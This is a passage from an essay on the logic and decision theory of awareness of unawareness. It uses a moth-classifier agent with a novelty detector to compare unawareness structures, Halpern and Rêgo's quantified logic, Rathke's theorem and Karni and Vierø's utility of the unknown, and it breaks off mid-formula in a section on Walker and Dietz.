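*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with several, some of which can describe more than others. In these models, called unawareness structures, a projection maps each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer space cannot express.

Suppose a richer space describes whether species 12 and species 101 are each in the trap, so it has four states. A poorer space describes only whether species 12 is in the trap, so it has two. The event "species 101 is in the trap" contains two of the richer space's states, and its negation contains the other two. The poorer space's states belong to neither, because they do not specify whether species 101 is present.

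*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011) defines knowledge and awareness in terms of the states an agent considers possible. At each state, these all lie in one space, which may be poorer than the space of the actual state. The agent knows E if all the states it considers possible belong to E. It is aware of E if their space is rich enough to express E, and otherwise it is unaware of E. The moth agent considers possible only states of the poorer space, even when one of the four richer states is actual. It may know that species 12 is in the trap, but it is unaware of species 101.

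The conditions of Dekel and colleagues now hold without ruling out unawareness. Let E be the event that species 101 is in the trap, so that U(E) consists of the four richer states. As KU introspection requires, the agent never knows U(E). The negation of K(U(E)) is no longer the set of all states whatsoever, because a negation contains only states that can express the event. It consists of the same four richer states. To know even this event, the agent would have to consider only richer states possible, and it considers only poorer ones. The proof therefore ends differently:

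U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = U(E)

The last term is U(E) instead of the empty set, so the result is harmless. Necessitation also holds. The agent knows the event made up of all the states in all the spaces, but it can know the tautologies it can express without knowing those it cannot.

An unawareness structure also includes the world as the agent sees it. The poorer space of two states is the moth agent's picture of the trap, and the agent could look at this picture without becoming aware of anything new. Schipper contrasts this with Fagin and Halpern's models, in which every world covers everything. An agent that saw such a model would become aware of whatever it had been missing.

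The same structures can represent one agent's knowledge that another is unaware of a particular thing. In an example from Schipper's survey, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, and knows that a potential buyer is unaware of it. The buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20 a share, and knows that the owner is unaware of it. The difficulty arises only when agents try to know this kind of thing about themselves.

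### Why "something" works where "this" does not

Suppose the moth agent explicitly knows that it is unaware of *q*, written X(¬Aq). Explicit knowledge requires awareness, so the agent is aware of the sentence ¬Aq. An agent is aware of a sentence only if it is aware of every basic proposition in it, so the agent is aware of *q*. But whatever an agent knows is true, so the agent is also unaware of *q*. This contradiction means that no agent can explicitly know that it is unaware of a particular proposition.

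Halpern and Rêgo avoid the contradiction by replacing *q* with a variable. Their formula for knowledge of unawareness is:

X(∃x ¬Ax)

The formula means that the agent explicitly knows that there is some sentence of which it is unaware. The sentence inside the brackets contains no basic proposition, so the agent can be aware of it without being aware of *q* or anything else in particular.

The order of X and ∃x changes the meaning. When X comes second, as in ∃x X(¬Ax), the formula means that there is a particular sentence that the agent knows it is unaware of. This is as contradictory as the version with *q*. The two orders differ in the way that knowing that somebody in the room stole the watch differs from knowing of a particular person in the room that he stole it.

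Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that the doctor is not aware of, but does not know what they are. Halpern and Rêgo model a similar case in which an investor hires a broker. Both are aware of the proposition that the stock market will probably rise tomorrow, but only the broker is aware of the proposition that a certain company will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's awareness state also contains the sentence "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". This sentence is true in the only world she considers possible, so she knows it explicitly. She does not explicitly know that she is unaware of the announcement, because her awareness state contains no sentence about it.

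The variable cannot stand for every sentence in the language, because deciding whether "every sentence is true" is true would then require first deciding whether that same sentence is true. Halpern and Rêgo therefore let the variable stand only for sentences without quantifiers such as "every" and "some". They give a complete set of axioms for the logic but prove that no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it holds in all models.

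Halpern and Rêgo point out that if an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all its basic propositions, then every agent is automatically aware of ∃x ¬Ax, because that sentence has no basic propositions. This holds even for an agent that has never reflected on its own limits. They think this is unreasonable for many applications, and offer a weaker rule under which an agent can be unaware of ∃x ¬Ax. The weaker rule matters for simple agents like the moth agent, because giving it a list of a hundred species does not obviously give it the idea of a sentence that it cannot entertain.

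### Being unsure whether one is aware of everything

A worse problem with the first version of this logic was that, under the usual restrictions, an agent could not be uncertain whether it was aware of everything. Every world had the same language, and the agent had the same awareness state in every world it considered possible. The sentence "I am aware of everything" was therefore true in all of those worlds or false in all of them, so the agent knew which. This meant that any agent that was unaware of something knew that it was. The moth agent would have known this before it saw any photographs, so it could not have learned it from a flag or anything else.

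In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), Halpern and Rêgo solved the problem by giving each world its own language. Suppose the agent is aware only of *p* and considers two worlds possible. In the first, the language contains only *p*, so the agent is aware of everything. In the second, the language also contains *q*, so the agent is unaware of something. The agent is aware of the same things in both worlds and does not know which one is actual, so it is unsure whether there is anything it is unaware of. To know that it is unaware of something, it has to rule out every world whose language contains only what it is already aware of. A detector's flag would have to meet this standard. Piermont later built a test of people's choices on this logic.

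Halpern and Rêgo explain that the agent can consider a world possible whose language contains *q*, even though it cannot entertain *q*, because *q* is only a label for something the agent does not understand. A modeller can swap *q* with another label for something outside the agent's awareness state without changing what the agent knows. The number of labels can still matter. For example, a doctor may suspect that there is one thing that a colleague is aware of and she is not, and another that only a specialist is aware of. A world that fits this suspicion needs at least two propositions that she cannot entertain.

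An agent can also have partial information about what it is unaware of. It can know, for instance, that there is a sentence that it is unaware of and that somebody else knows to be true:

X₁(∃x (¬A₁x ∧ K₂x))

Here the subscript 1 marks the agent and 2 the other person. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that such information may build up until the agent can describe the missing proposition well enough to talk about it. People then usually coin a name for it and add the name to their language. Halpern and Rêgo do not model this step, so their logic describes an agent before or after its awareness grows, but not how it grows.

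Under natural assumptions, the part of the revised logic without quantifiers has the same axioms as the logic of unawareness structures. The two approaches therefore agree on ordinary awareness and knowledge, but Halpern and Rêgo say it is unclear how to represent knowledge of unawareness directly in an unawareness structure. Schipper describes a simpler alternative by Walker, which replaces the quantifier with ready-made sentences such as "agent 1 is aware of everything". This is enough for many examples, but it cannot express more detailed claims, such as "agent 1 is aware of at most one proposition that agent 2 is not".

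Board and Chung found the same problem independently and also solved it by letting worlds differ in what they contain. But *Object-Based Unawareness* (2007) makes agents aware or unaware of objects instead of sentences. The variable in "there is something I am unaware of" then stands for an object, and an agent can have its own view of which objects exist in each world. The logic can express "I am not sure whether there is anything I am unaware of" and "I am not sure whether somebody else is aware of something that I am not."

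This suits the moth case because the agent's thought is about a species, not a sentence. Board and Chung use first-order logic, which also has predicates that apply to objects. An agent that understands "eats crops" can think "there is a species that I am unaware of and that eats crops" without being able to pick out the species. In *Object-based unawareness*, Board and Chung (2021) prove that a set of axioms exactly characterises their models, which separate what an agent is unaware of from what it merely does not know. In *Two models of unawareness*, Board, Chung and Schipper (2010) show that every unawareness structure, the kind of model with several state spaces, can fit inside an object-based model, and that the reverse holds under certain restrictions.

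### Rathke's theorem

A recent result seems to point the other way. In an April preprint, *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) argues that an agent can never know whether she knows everything. The model has a single state space Ω and a knowledge operator K, and makes only two assumptions. Truth requires that K(E) ⊆ E, so the agent knows only what is true. Monotonicity requires that if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Rathke does not assume necessitation, so there may be states in which the agent does not know Ω. These states make up ¬K(Ω), which represents her lack of knowledge.

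The theorem is that K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅, and the proof is short:

1. By Truth, K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
2. Since ¬K(Ω) ⊆ Ω, Monotonicity gives K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ K(Ω).
3. No state belongs both to K(Ω) and to its complement ¬K(Ω), so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty.

There is therefore no state in which the agent knows that she does not know Ω.

Suppose an agent is awake by day and asleep at night. By day she knows that it is day, and at night she knows nothing. With Ω = {day, night}, this gives K(Ω) = {day} and ¬K(Ω) = {night}. The example satisfies Truth and Monotonicity. Here Rathke's theorem means that she never knows that she is asleep, because at night she knows nothing and by day she is awake, so Truth rules out her knowing that she is asleep.

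Every example has this shape, because Monotonicity ensures that an agent who does not know Ω knows no event. Dekel and colleagues had derived the same all-or-nothing ignorance from monotonicity. It is a poor model of someone who has overlooked one species of moth but knows a hundred others.

Rathke's conclusion that the agent "cannot know if she knows everything or not" also goes further than the theorem, which rules out only her knowing that she does not know Ω. By day the sleeper knows Ω and knows that she knows it, since K(K(Ω)) = K({day}) = {day}. Rathke argues that she cannot tell by introspection whether ¬K(Ω) is empty, because K(¬K(Ω)) is empty either way. That is correct, but "knowing everything" here means that K(Ω) equals Ω, which is a fact about all the states together and not an event that she could know at one of them.

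Learning more does not remove the limit. Let K₀ be the agent's initial knowledge and K₁ her later knowledge, and suppose she comes to know an event that lay wholly outside K₀(Ω). Rathke shows that K₁(¬K₀(Ω)) is then not empty, so she can know that she did not know everything before. But the theorem also applies to K₁, so K₁(¬K₁(Ω)) is empty and she cannot know that any ignorance remains.

None of this contradicts Halpern and Rêgo, whose agent can know that there is something she is unaware of. The two models differ in what they take knowledge to be about and in which rules it obeys:

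| | Rathke | Halpern and Rêgo |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | Events | Sentences |
| Truth | Assumed | Holds if she always considers the actual world possible |
| Monotonicity | Assumed | Fails for explicit knowledge |
| Tautologies | All the same event, Ω, which she may not know | Known explicitly if she is aware of them |
| Awareness operator | None | Separate from knowledge |
| "There is something" | Not expressible | Expressible with a quantifier |

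Explicit knowledge is not monotonic in Halpern and Rêgo's logic. An agent who explicitly knows *p* does not explicitly know "*p* or *q*" if she is unaware of *q*, even though "*p* or *q*" follows from *p*. She can therefore be unaware of *q* and keep the rest of her knowledge, including any knowledge she has that she is unaware of something.

The closest result in their logic to Rathke's theorem is that an agent cannot explicitly know that she does not explicitly know "*q* or not *q*". To know this she would have to be aware of *q*, and then she would know the tautology. The two models agree on this point. Rathke's model has no counterpart to X(∃x ¬Ax), so the theorem does not bear on whether an agent can know that there is something she is unaware of.

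## Whether a flag meets the definition of awareness of unawareness

Halpern and Rêgo express knowledge of unawareness with the formula X(∃x ¬Ax), which describes an agent, whereas a flag describes a single photograph. No published work seems to apply the formula to novelty detectors, so any link between the two is an inference that needs several premises a detector does not supply.

### From a poor fit to an unconceived possibility

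An agent that receives a flag might draw any of three conclusions:

- This moth fits no species on my list.
- My list of species is incomplete.
- There are possibilities I cannot conceive of.

To conclude that the moth fits no listed species, the agent has to assume that the species, not the photograph, caused the low score. The standard terms, given by Li and colleagues, are covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their correct labels (as when a camera switches to infrared), and semantic shift, which introduces a new class. A detector can respond to either. There may also have been no shift at all, because the moth could be a very pale specimen of species 12, a rare member of the same population that supplied the training photographs.

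The agent can conclude that its list is incomplete only if it also assumes that the list was meant to cover the thing in the photograph. A dead leaf fits no species of moth, but its absence doesn't make a list of moths incomplete. Whether a hybrid of species 12 and species 40 reveals a gap depends on what the list is for.

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) gives the closest formal account of this step. In it, a predictor has a set of hypotheses about the process that produces its observations, and tries to falsify them one by one. If it falsifies them all, the set is misspecified, meaning that no hypothesis in it describes the process adequately. For example, if the only known sequences are 000 and 011, a first symbol of 1 is enough to show that the set is misspecified. With random processes the predictor cannot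 be certain, so it rejects a hypothesis once the observations are sufficiently untypical of that hypothesis.

A set of hypotheses can be misspecified without missing a species, though, because a hypothesis about a photograph has to cover the camera and the light as well as the moth. If all the agent's hypotheses assume daylight, an infrared photograph of species 12 could falsify them all, even though species 12 is on the list. An agent that had never conceived of infrared cameras would then correctly believe that it had overlooked something, but it would be mistaken to look for a missing species.

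The agent can conclude that there are possibilities it cannot conceive of only if it assumes that whatever is missing from the list is also missing from its awareness state. For example, a museum curator who trains a classifier on the hundred most common species might be able to name five thousand others. She could learn from a flag that the list was incomplete without learning that she was unaware of anything.

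The moth agent differs from the curator because it cannot entertain any species beyond the hundred. It may still have concepts of size and colour, and could perhaps combine these, with some effort, into the idea of an unlisted green moth with a 60 mm wingspan. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as unaware if it lacks a concept, as people lacked "electron" before the late nineteenth century, or if it has failed to combine familiar concepts, as with a greenhouse effect on a global scale. By their test, an agent that would have to stop and reflect before forming the combination is unaware of it for the time being.

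To make the argument easier to check, let p₁ be the sentence "the moth belongs to species 1", and so on up to p₁₀₀.

1. None of p₁ to p₁₀₀ is true.
2. Some sentence of the form "the moth belongs to species *s*" is true.
3. So there is a sentence of this form other than p₁ to p₁₀₀.
4. The agent is aware of no sentence of this form other than p₁ to p₁₀₀.
5. So there is a sentence that the agent is unaware of.

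The first premise contains only propositions the agent is already aware of, so an agent could know it without being unaware of anything. Halpern and Rêgo allow worlds whose language contains just these hundred sentences, all of them false. To rule out such a world, the agent has to accept that every moth belongs to some species and that its species can be stated in some sentence. The agent also has to know where its own list ends, which Halpern and Rêgo usually ensure by assuming that agents know what they are aware of. The formula holds only if the agent itself explicitly knows all the premises. It is not enough for them to be true or for an engineer to know them.

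### When flags and gaps come apart

A flag and a gap in the agent's hypotheses can each occur without the other. In this table, the agent's hypothesis space is adequate for a photograph if it includes the moth's species.

| | Hypothesis space adequate | Hypothesis space inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | A badly lit photograph of species 12 | An unlisted moth that resembles none of the hundred species |
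| Not flagged | A clear photograph of species 12 | An unlisted moth whose features match those of species 40 |

A flag is not sufficient for unawareness, because a badly lit photograph can trigger one even if the agent's list is complete. It is not necessary either, because a moth that the agent cannot conceive of can be classified as species 40 without triggering a flag. Unawareness also continues when nothing is flagged, so an agent that cannot conceive of species 101 is unaware of it even on nights when only species 12 comes to the trap.

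Some unawareness has nothing to do with inputs, so no detector could reveal it. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist, loosely based on an episode in Australia in the 1920s, who is considering whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it does not occur to her that it might eat native plants instead. She knows exactly which moth she has, and a perfect detector would rightly stay silent. What she has overlooked is something the moth might do. (The real moth did eradicate the cactus.)

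Awareness of unawareness also does not require a flag. A doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows there are relevant things she is unaware of, just from knowing what specialists are.

### Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

A framework by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, helps explain how these mismatches arise. They first set it out at greater length in 2020. It separates three places where something can be new. A state of the world *w′* is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in the agent's experience:

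min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ

Here E is the record of all the states the agent has encountered, D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ is a threshold. Observation novelty applies a similar test to the agent's sensor inputs. A flag is a case of agent novelty, which occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or when it enters a special state reserved for novel inputs.

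A badly lit photograph of a familiar species can trigger a flag even though nothing in the world is new. Boult and colleagues call this "faux" novelty. They also distinguish two ways for real novelty to go unflagged. If the photograph shows a new wing pattern but the network's features do not register it, the novelty is "ignored", and a better detector might catch it. If two species differ only in ultraviolet light and the camera does not record ultraviolet, the novelty is "imperceptible", and no detector could catch it from the photograph.

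An agent can also do well without noticing a novelty. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent chose each push by simulating what would happen next. When the researchers changed gravity but left the old value in the agent's simulation, the agent kept the pole up just as well across a wide range of values. But a steady sideways force on the cart hurt its performance, because it changes which push is best.

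World novelty differs from unawareness because it depends on what the agent has met, not on what it can conceive of. Suppose species 101 has come to the trap fifty times and the classifier has called it species 40 every time. The fifty-first visit is not a world novelty, because the record of experience includes the earlier visits whether or not the agent noticed anything about them. Yet the agent still cannot conceive of the species. If engineers had instead added species 73 to the list from a museum drawing, its first visit would be a world novelty even though the agent was already aware of the species.

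Boult and colleagues add that, in general, only an oracle with access to the full record and the true measure of difference can determine whether something is new in the world. The moth agent has no such access, so although it can see that a photograph has been flagged, it cannot tell from the flag whether its list was adequate.

### "Unknown" as one more class

One objection is that a flag expresses only ordinary uncertainty, because "unknown" is just one more class. Prijatelj and colleagues add a symbol "?" for unknown observations to the *k* symbols that a predictor already has. A probability distribution over the known symbols is then the special case in which "?" has probability zero. On this view, an agent that assigns 0.9 to its hundred species together and 0.1 to "?" is uncertain which of 101 possible answers is right, but it isn't unaware of any of them.

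The usual reply is that the members of "?" share no description except that they are not on the list, so what "?" covers changes with the list. When an entomologist names a new species, the agent removes it from "?", while species 12 keeps all its members. The objection is stronger against a background class trained on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network with cups as examples of "other", and it learned roughly what cups look like, so its extra class was one more known class.

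This reply does not settle the matter, because people define many ordinary categories by exclusion. The word "invertebrate" covers worms and octopuses, which have little in common besides lacking a backbone, and a zoologist can use it without being unaware of any animal. Likewise, the curator can use "none of the hundred" for moths she could name if asked. The answer depends on whether the agent can list the possibilities that "?" covers, which the moth agent cannot do.

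This difference fits the distinction Prijatelj and colleagues draw between undetermined and undefined expressions. An expression is undetermined if its value is not yet known but could be found, and undefined if no description gives it a meaning. For the moth agent, whether a blurred photograph shows species 12 or species 40 is undetermined. The probability that it shows species 101 in particular is undefined, because the agent has no description of species 101. Treating "?" as a class gives the agent a single probability for everything outside its list, but no way to divide it among particular species.

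*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) brings a similar dispute from economics to AI. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned probabilities to "every conceivable event". Lehman and colleagues side with Knight and roughly equate his uncertainty with "unknown unknowns". They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could have assigned a probability to the invention of the wheel beforehand, because identifying that event would have meant inventing the wheel.

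Friedman's phrase covers only events that somebody can conceive of, so it does not obviously apply to species 101. But someone living before the wheel could have assigned a probability to a neighbour inventing something useful that nobody had yet thought of, and a flag puts the moth agent in a similar position. Lehman and colleagues describe known unknowns as cases where the relevant quantities are known or can be estimated. The flagged moth only partly fits this description, because the agent might be able to estimate how often unlisted moths turn up, but not what any of them is like.

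### Whether false alarms leave room for belief

Another objection is that detectors raise too many false alarms for a flag to give an agent knowledge that it has overlooked something. The figures are even less favourable than they first appear, because a single flag provides much less evidence about the list than about the moth.

Suppose the agent gives its list a 50 per cent chance of being complete, and the detector flags 95 per cent of photographs of unlisted species and 5 per cent of the rest. If the list is incomplete, 1 per cent of photographs show an unlisted species, so the detector flags 5.9 per cent of all photographs, compared with 5 per cent if the list is complete. A flag raises the probability that this particular moth is unlisted from 0.005 to about 0.09. But it raises the probability that the list is incomplete only from 0.5 to 0.54, because it multiplies the odds by 5.9/5,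 or 1.18.

The total number of flags is much better evidence. In every 10,000 photographs, the detector should flag about 500 if the list is complete, with a standard deviation of about 22, and about 590 if it is incomplete. If it flags 590, the odds that the list is incomplete rise by a factor of roughly 3,200. This assumes that the photographs are independent and that the false alarm rate stays at 5 per cent. A dusty lens that raised the rate to 5.9 per cent would produce the same total even if the list were complete.

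Even strong evidence of this kind falls short of knowledge in the strict sense. Halpern and Rêgo usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent could receive the same flags in two different worlds. In one, unlisted moths have been visiting the trap. In the other, the list is complete, the agent is aware of everything, and the lens is dusty. If the agent has no other information, it cannot tell these worlds apart. When the first is actual, it still considers the second possible, so it does not know that there is anything it is unaware of.

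On this definition, the objection is correct about knowledge, but by the same reasoning no one could learn anything from a fallible instrument. Awareness of unawareness requires only belief, and a long run of excess flags can make that belief reasonable. Halpern and Rêgo prove that their axioms are complete with or without the assumption that whatever is known is true, and without it the same formula could describe a belief. They say a fuller model would also need probabilities, and they expected no special difficulty in adding these, although they had not checked the details.

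The belief can also be true by luck. Suppose the agent takes a flag on a badly lit photograph of species 12 as proof that it has overlooked a species. If species 101 happens to live in a nearby wood and has never come to the trap, the agent is right that there is a moth it has not conceived of, but the photograph was not of that moth. Few philosophers would call this belief knowledge, yet it meets the definition of awareness of unawareness.

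### Whose awareness it is

Three systems could use the same detector and differ in who, if anyone, is aware of being unaware.

In an automatic trap, a flag trips a switch that closes a shutter and keeps the moth inside. The trap has a special state for novel inputs, so it meets Boult and colleagues' definition of agent novelty. But it has no beliefs about species or about itself, so it is not aware of its unawareness. Keeping the moth may still be the right response, because a system can respond well to novelty without thinking about what it has failed to conceive of. Lehman and colleagues give examples of animals that do this by following simple rules. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, a rule that would also protect a toad from a kind of large predator that no toad had met before.

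Halpern and Rêgo's logic gives odd results for such a trap. Under the stricter of their two rules for awareness, every agent is automatically aware of the sentence "there is something I am unaware of", so a switch would be too. Their revised axioms also imply that an agent aware of no basic proposition explicitly knows that it is aware of none, which is absurd for a switch.

Their weaker rule avoids this by allowing an agent to be aware of nothing, but it makes no difference for an agent that is aware of even one basic proposition. An agent that is aware of *p* is also aware of "I am not aware of *p*", and replacing *p* with a variable gives "there is something I am not aware of". To model an agent that has the idea of a moth but not the idea of its own unawareness, a modeller has to drop both rules and choose the agent's awareness state directly. The logic therefore cannot settle whether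 a particular system has the thought, because that depends on how the system works.

Now suppose that the detector writes its flags to a log that only an engineer reads. The moth agent never receives the flags, so it is no more aware of its unawareness than the automatic trap. If the engineer looks at the flagged photograph and recognises species 101, she knows that the agent is unaware of that species, but she is aware of it herself, so nobody is aware of their own unawareness. If she does not recognise the moth either, the flag may lead her to believe that there is a species she has never conceived of.

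An engineer who installs a novelty detector probably expects, even before the first flag, that she has missed something, since she would otherwise have little reason to install it. If so, she is already planning for the kind of awareness growth that Steele and Stefánsson describe.

The moth agent meets the definition only if it uses flags in its own reasoning. It would need to represent the hundred species as a list that might have gaps, treat flags as evidence about those gaps, and act on the resulting belief. One test is to tell the agent that the lens had been dusty all week. An agent reasoning about its list would become less confident that a species was missing, whereas the automatic trap would keep its shutter closed.

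Labelling a variable "list incomplete" would not be enough to make a program aware of its unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make good sense of what an agent believes, or is aware of, without considering some function its beliefs perform, and the function they focus on is decision-making. If the program raises the variable's value with every flag but never uses it in a choice, there seems to be little reason to count the variable as a belief. A flag is thus not itself awareness of unawareness, though flags can help an agent that reasons in the right way become aware of its unawareness.

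The difference can change what an agent does. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that uses the size and thickness of a mushroom's cap to decide whether to eat it. An unfamiliar mushroom might fall within the edible range on both, so an agent that generalises from past examples would eat it. An agent that took seriously the possibility of mushrooms it had never conceived of could refuse it just because it was new. But Lehman and colleagues point out that open-set methods aim to detect novelty without addressing how to respond to it, and that the right response depends heavily on context. Refusing a mushroom that might be deadly is an easy choice when other food is available, but a much harder one when the agent is starving.

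## Choosing when some outcomes cannot be described

An agent that finds an unfamiliar mushroom has to decide whether to eat it without being able to say what eating it might do. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to list each action's possible outcomes, multiply each outcome's utility (a number for how good it is) by its probability, add the results, and take the action with the highest total. This seems to require a complete list of outcomes, and an agent that is aware of its unawareness does not believe it has one.

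### Two medicines and nine states

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) extends the standard method to agents who expect that they might discover outcomes they cannot yet imagine. In its example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same complaint, such as high cholesterol. Each medicine can succeed or fail. Patients have taken the old one for years, while the new one was approved only recently but did better in tests. Either might also have a long-term side effect that nobody has thought of. Karni and Vierø use *x* to stand for any such result. It means "none of the above", so it may cover one unknown result, many or none.

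A state in this model specifies what each medicine would do if the patient took it. There are three possible results for each of two medicines, so there are nine states:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | success | failure | *x* |
| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | *x* | *x* | *x* |

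The patient can fully describe the first four states. In each of the other five, at least one medicine has an effect she cannot describe. A third medicine would raise the total to 27 states, and she could fully describe only eight of them.

Using the table, the patient can treat one medicine as more likely to surprise her than the other. If she thinks the old medicine can no longer surprise her after so many years, she gives s₅, s₆ and s₉ a probability of zero but can still give s₇ and s₈ a positive probability. Karni and Vierø add that the same method works for someone who has merely forgotten to consider a familiar outcome. She can let *x* stand for whatever she has left out.

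### Which bets anyone can settle

Karni and Vierø infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices, so they offer people only options that somebody could deliver once the facts came out.

A bet that pays $10 if either medicine has an unforeseen effect meets this condition, because everyone can tell afterwards whether one appeared. If the patient is indifferent between this bet and a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $10, she gives s₅ to s₉ a combined probability of 0.1.

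Offering *x* itself as the prize is harder. A seller who promised "whatever new result appears" can keep the promise only in s₅ to s₉, because nothing new appears in s₁ to s₄. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an option to give *x* only in s₅ to s₉. The new medicine is such an option, since it gives the patient *x* in s₇, s₈ and s₉ and a known result in the other states.

Karni and Vierø reject the simpler approach of adding *x* to the list of prizes in a standard model, because the patient would then need preferences about receiving *x* for certain, which means nothing if no such result exists. A standard model also fixes its states in advance, so it could not represent the probability of discovering a new result.

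### The utility of the unknown

Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, mostly the usual ones for expected utility, then she chooses as if she gave each option *f* the value

V(f) = Σ_{s in D} π(s) u(f(s)) + Σ_{s not in D} π(s) u\*(f(s))

Here *D* is the set of fully describable states, π(s) is her probability for state *s*, and f(s) is what the option gives her in that state. The function u gives the utilities of known outcomes, and u\* extends u with one more number, u\*(x), the utility of the unknown.

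One of the axioms ensures there is only one such number. It requires that her ranking of *x* against known outcomes in s₅ to s₉ does not depend on what the option yields in s₁ to s₄. Without it, *x* could be worth different amounts in different options.

Suppose the patient gives failure a utility of 0 and success a utility of 1. If, in s₅ to s₉, she is indifferent between *x* and a 30 per cent chance of success with failure otherwise, then u\*(x) is 0.3. This utility can exceed 1 if the unknown excites her more than success does, and it can be negative if the unknown frightens her more than failure does.

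Suppose the patient expects no surprises from the old medicine and gives the other states these probabilities: 0.5 for s₁, 0.2 for s₂, 0.1 each for s₃ and s₄, 0.06 for s₇ and 0.04 for s₈. The old medicine succeeds in s₁, s₃ and s₇, so its value is 0.66. The new medicine succeeds in s₁ and s₂ and has an unforeseen effect in s₇ and s₈, so its value is 0.70 + 0.1 × u\*(x). She should take the new medicine if u\*(x) is above −0.4. If u\*(x) is −1, she takes the old one, even though the new one is more likely to succeed. Someone who had never thought of unforeseen effects would take the new medicine, because she would compare the two only in s₁ to s₄, where the new one does better.

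Karni and Vierø describe u\*(x) as an attitude, such as fear or excitement. The axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with some value of u\*(x), so two patients with the same medical evidence can choose differently without either making a mistake.

### What a flag is worth

Karni and Vierø's method suggests how an agent might act on a flag, although they do not discuss detectors. Suppose the moth agent can release a flagged moth, trusting the classifier's name for it, or defer by keeping the moth and writing to the museum. The loss is 0 for releasing a familiar moth, 20 for releasing a novel one, and 1 for deferring in either case. If *p* is the probability that the moth is novel, releasing it has an expected loss of 20*p*. The agent should defer when 20*p* exceeds 1, or when *p* is above 0.05.

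If 1 per cent of photographs show new species, a moth flagged by the detector described earlier has a 0.16 probability of being novel. Releasing it has an expected loss of 3.2, so the agent should defer. If only 0.1 per cent of photographs show new species, the probability falls to 0.019 and the expected loss to 0.38, so the agent should release the moth despite the flag.

The cost of deferring is easy to estimate from postage and the museum's time. The 20, however, is a guess about something the agent can't describe, and other guesses change the choice:

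| Cost of releasing a novel moth | Expected cost when *p* = 0.16 | Choice | Expected cost when *p* = 0.019 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | Release | 0.10 | Release |
| 20 | 3.2 | Defer | 0.38 | Release |
| 60 | 9.6 | Defer | 1.14 | Defer |
| 1,000 | 160 | Defer | 19 | Defer |

The choice changes when the guess reaches 1/*p*, which is about 6 in the first setting and a little over 50 in the second. An engineer who is confident that the average loss from a novel moth would be more than 6 can therefore have the agent defer in the first setting without deciding between 20 and 1,000. In the second setting, the choice depends on which of those figures she uses, and a better detector would not help her choose between them.

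The 20 also combines the chance that an unlisted moth has an unforeseen effect with the average loss from such an effect, which the medicine example keeps separate. In Karni and Vierø's model, *x* is an unforeseen result of an action, whereas a flag concerns an unfamiliar input. Most unlisted moths probably do nothing remarkable when released. If one in ten has an unforeseen effect and the average loss from such an effect is 200, the average loss per unlisted moth is 20. A listed moth can also have unforeseen effects, as the conservationist's cactus-eating moth might have, but a calculation that begins with a flag leaves them out.

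Deferring may also have results that nobody has thought of, which a rule that treats deferral as safe ignores. Suppose that keeping the flagged moth has a 0.12 probability of some unforeseen harm to the museum, also costing 20. In the first setting, deferring then has an expected cost of 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, against 3.2 for release, so the agent should release the moth. The choice depends on how much more likely one action is than the other to have an unforeseen result.

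An agent could also refuse to put a number on the unknown. Karni and Vierø contrast their approach with one by the economists Grant and Quiggin, in which every unforeseen outcome is either better or worse than all the known ones. Any action that could lead to a bad surprise then ranks below every action that is free of surprises, however unlikely the surprise is. If the moth agent believed that release could lead to a bad surprise and that deferral could not lead to any surprise, it would defer on every flag in both settings. The agent would not need to guess the 20, but almost all the moths it sent to the museum in the second setting would be familiar.

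### Aversion to ignorance

Karni and Vierø's agent cannot describe the outcome itself. In *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, Walker and Dietz (2018) consider agents who know the range of possible payoffs but cannot describe everything that determines which payoff they will get.

Walker and Dietz give the example of an oil trader who is considering buying oil futures. She can think of only two circumstances that would affect the oil price in six months, peace and war in the Middle East. She thinks the price could be anywhere from $70 to $115 a barrel if there is peace, and from $85 to $130 if there is war. She can also bet on a horse called Mighty Monty, which she is sure will win if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose if it has not. In Walker and Dietz's terms, she understands the horse bet, because the circumstances she can think of settle what it pays,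 but she does not understand the oil futures, because peace or war would still leave their payoff open.

Suppose she prefers a bet that pays $100 if the horse wins to one that pays $100 if the oil price ends above $110, and also prefers a bet that pays $100 if the horse loses to one that pays $100 if the price does not end above $110. Probabilities alone can't explain both preferences, because the first would mean that she thinks the horse more likely to win than the price to end above $110, and the second would mean the reverse. Walker and Dietz think she may reasonably have both preferences, because in each case she is choosing the bet she understands.

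They represent such a person as valuing an action *a* at

V(a) = Σ_s π(s) u(E_s[φ(payoff of a)])

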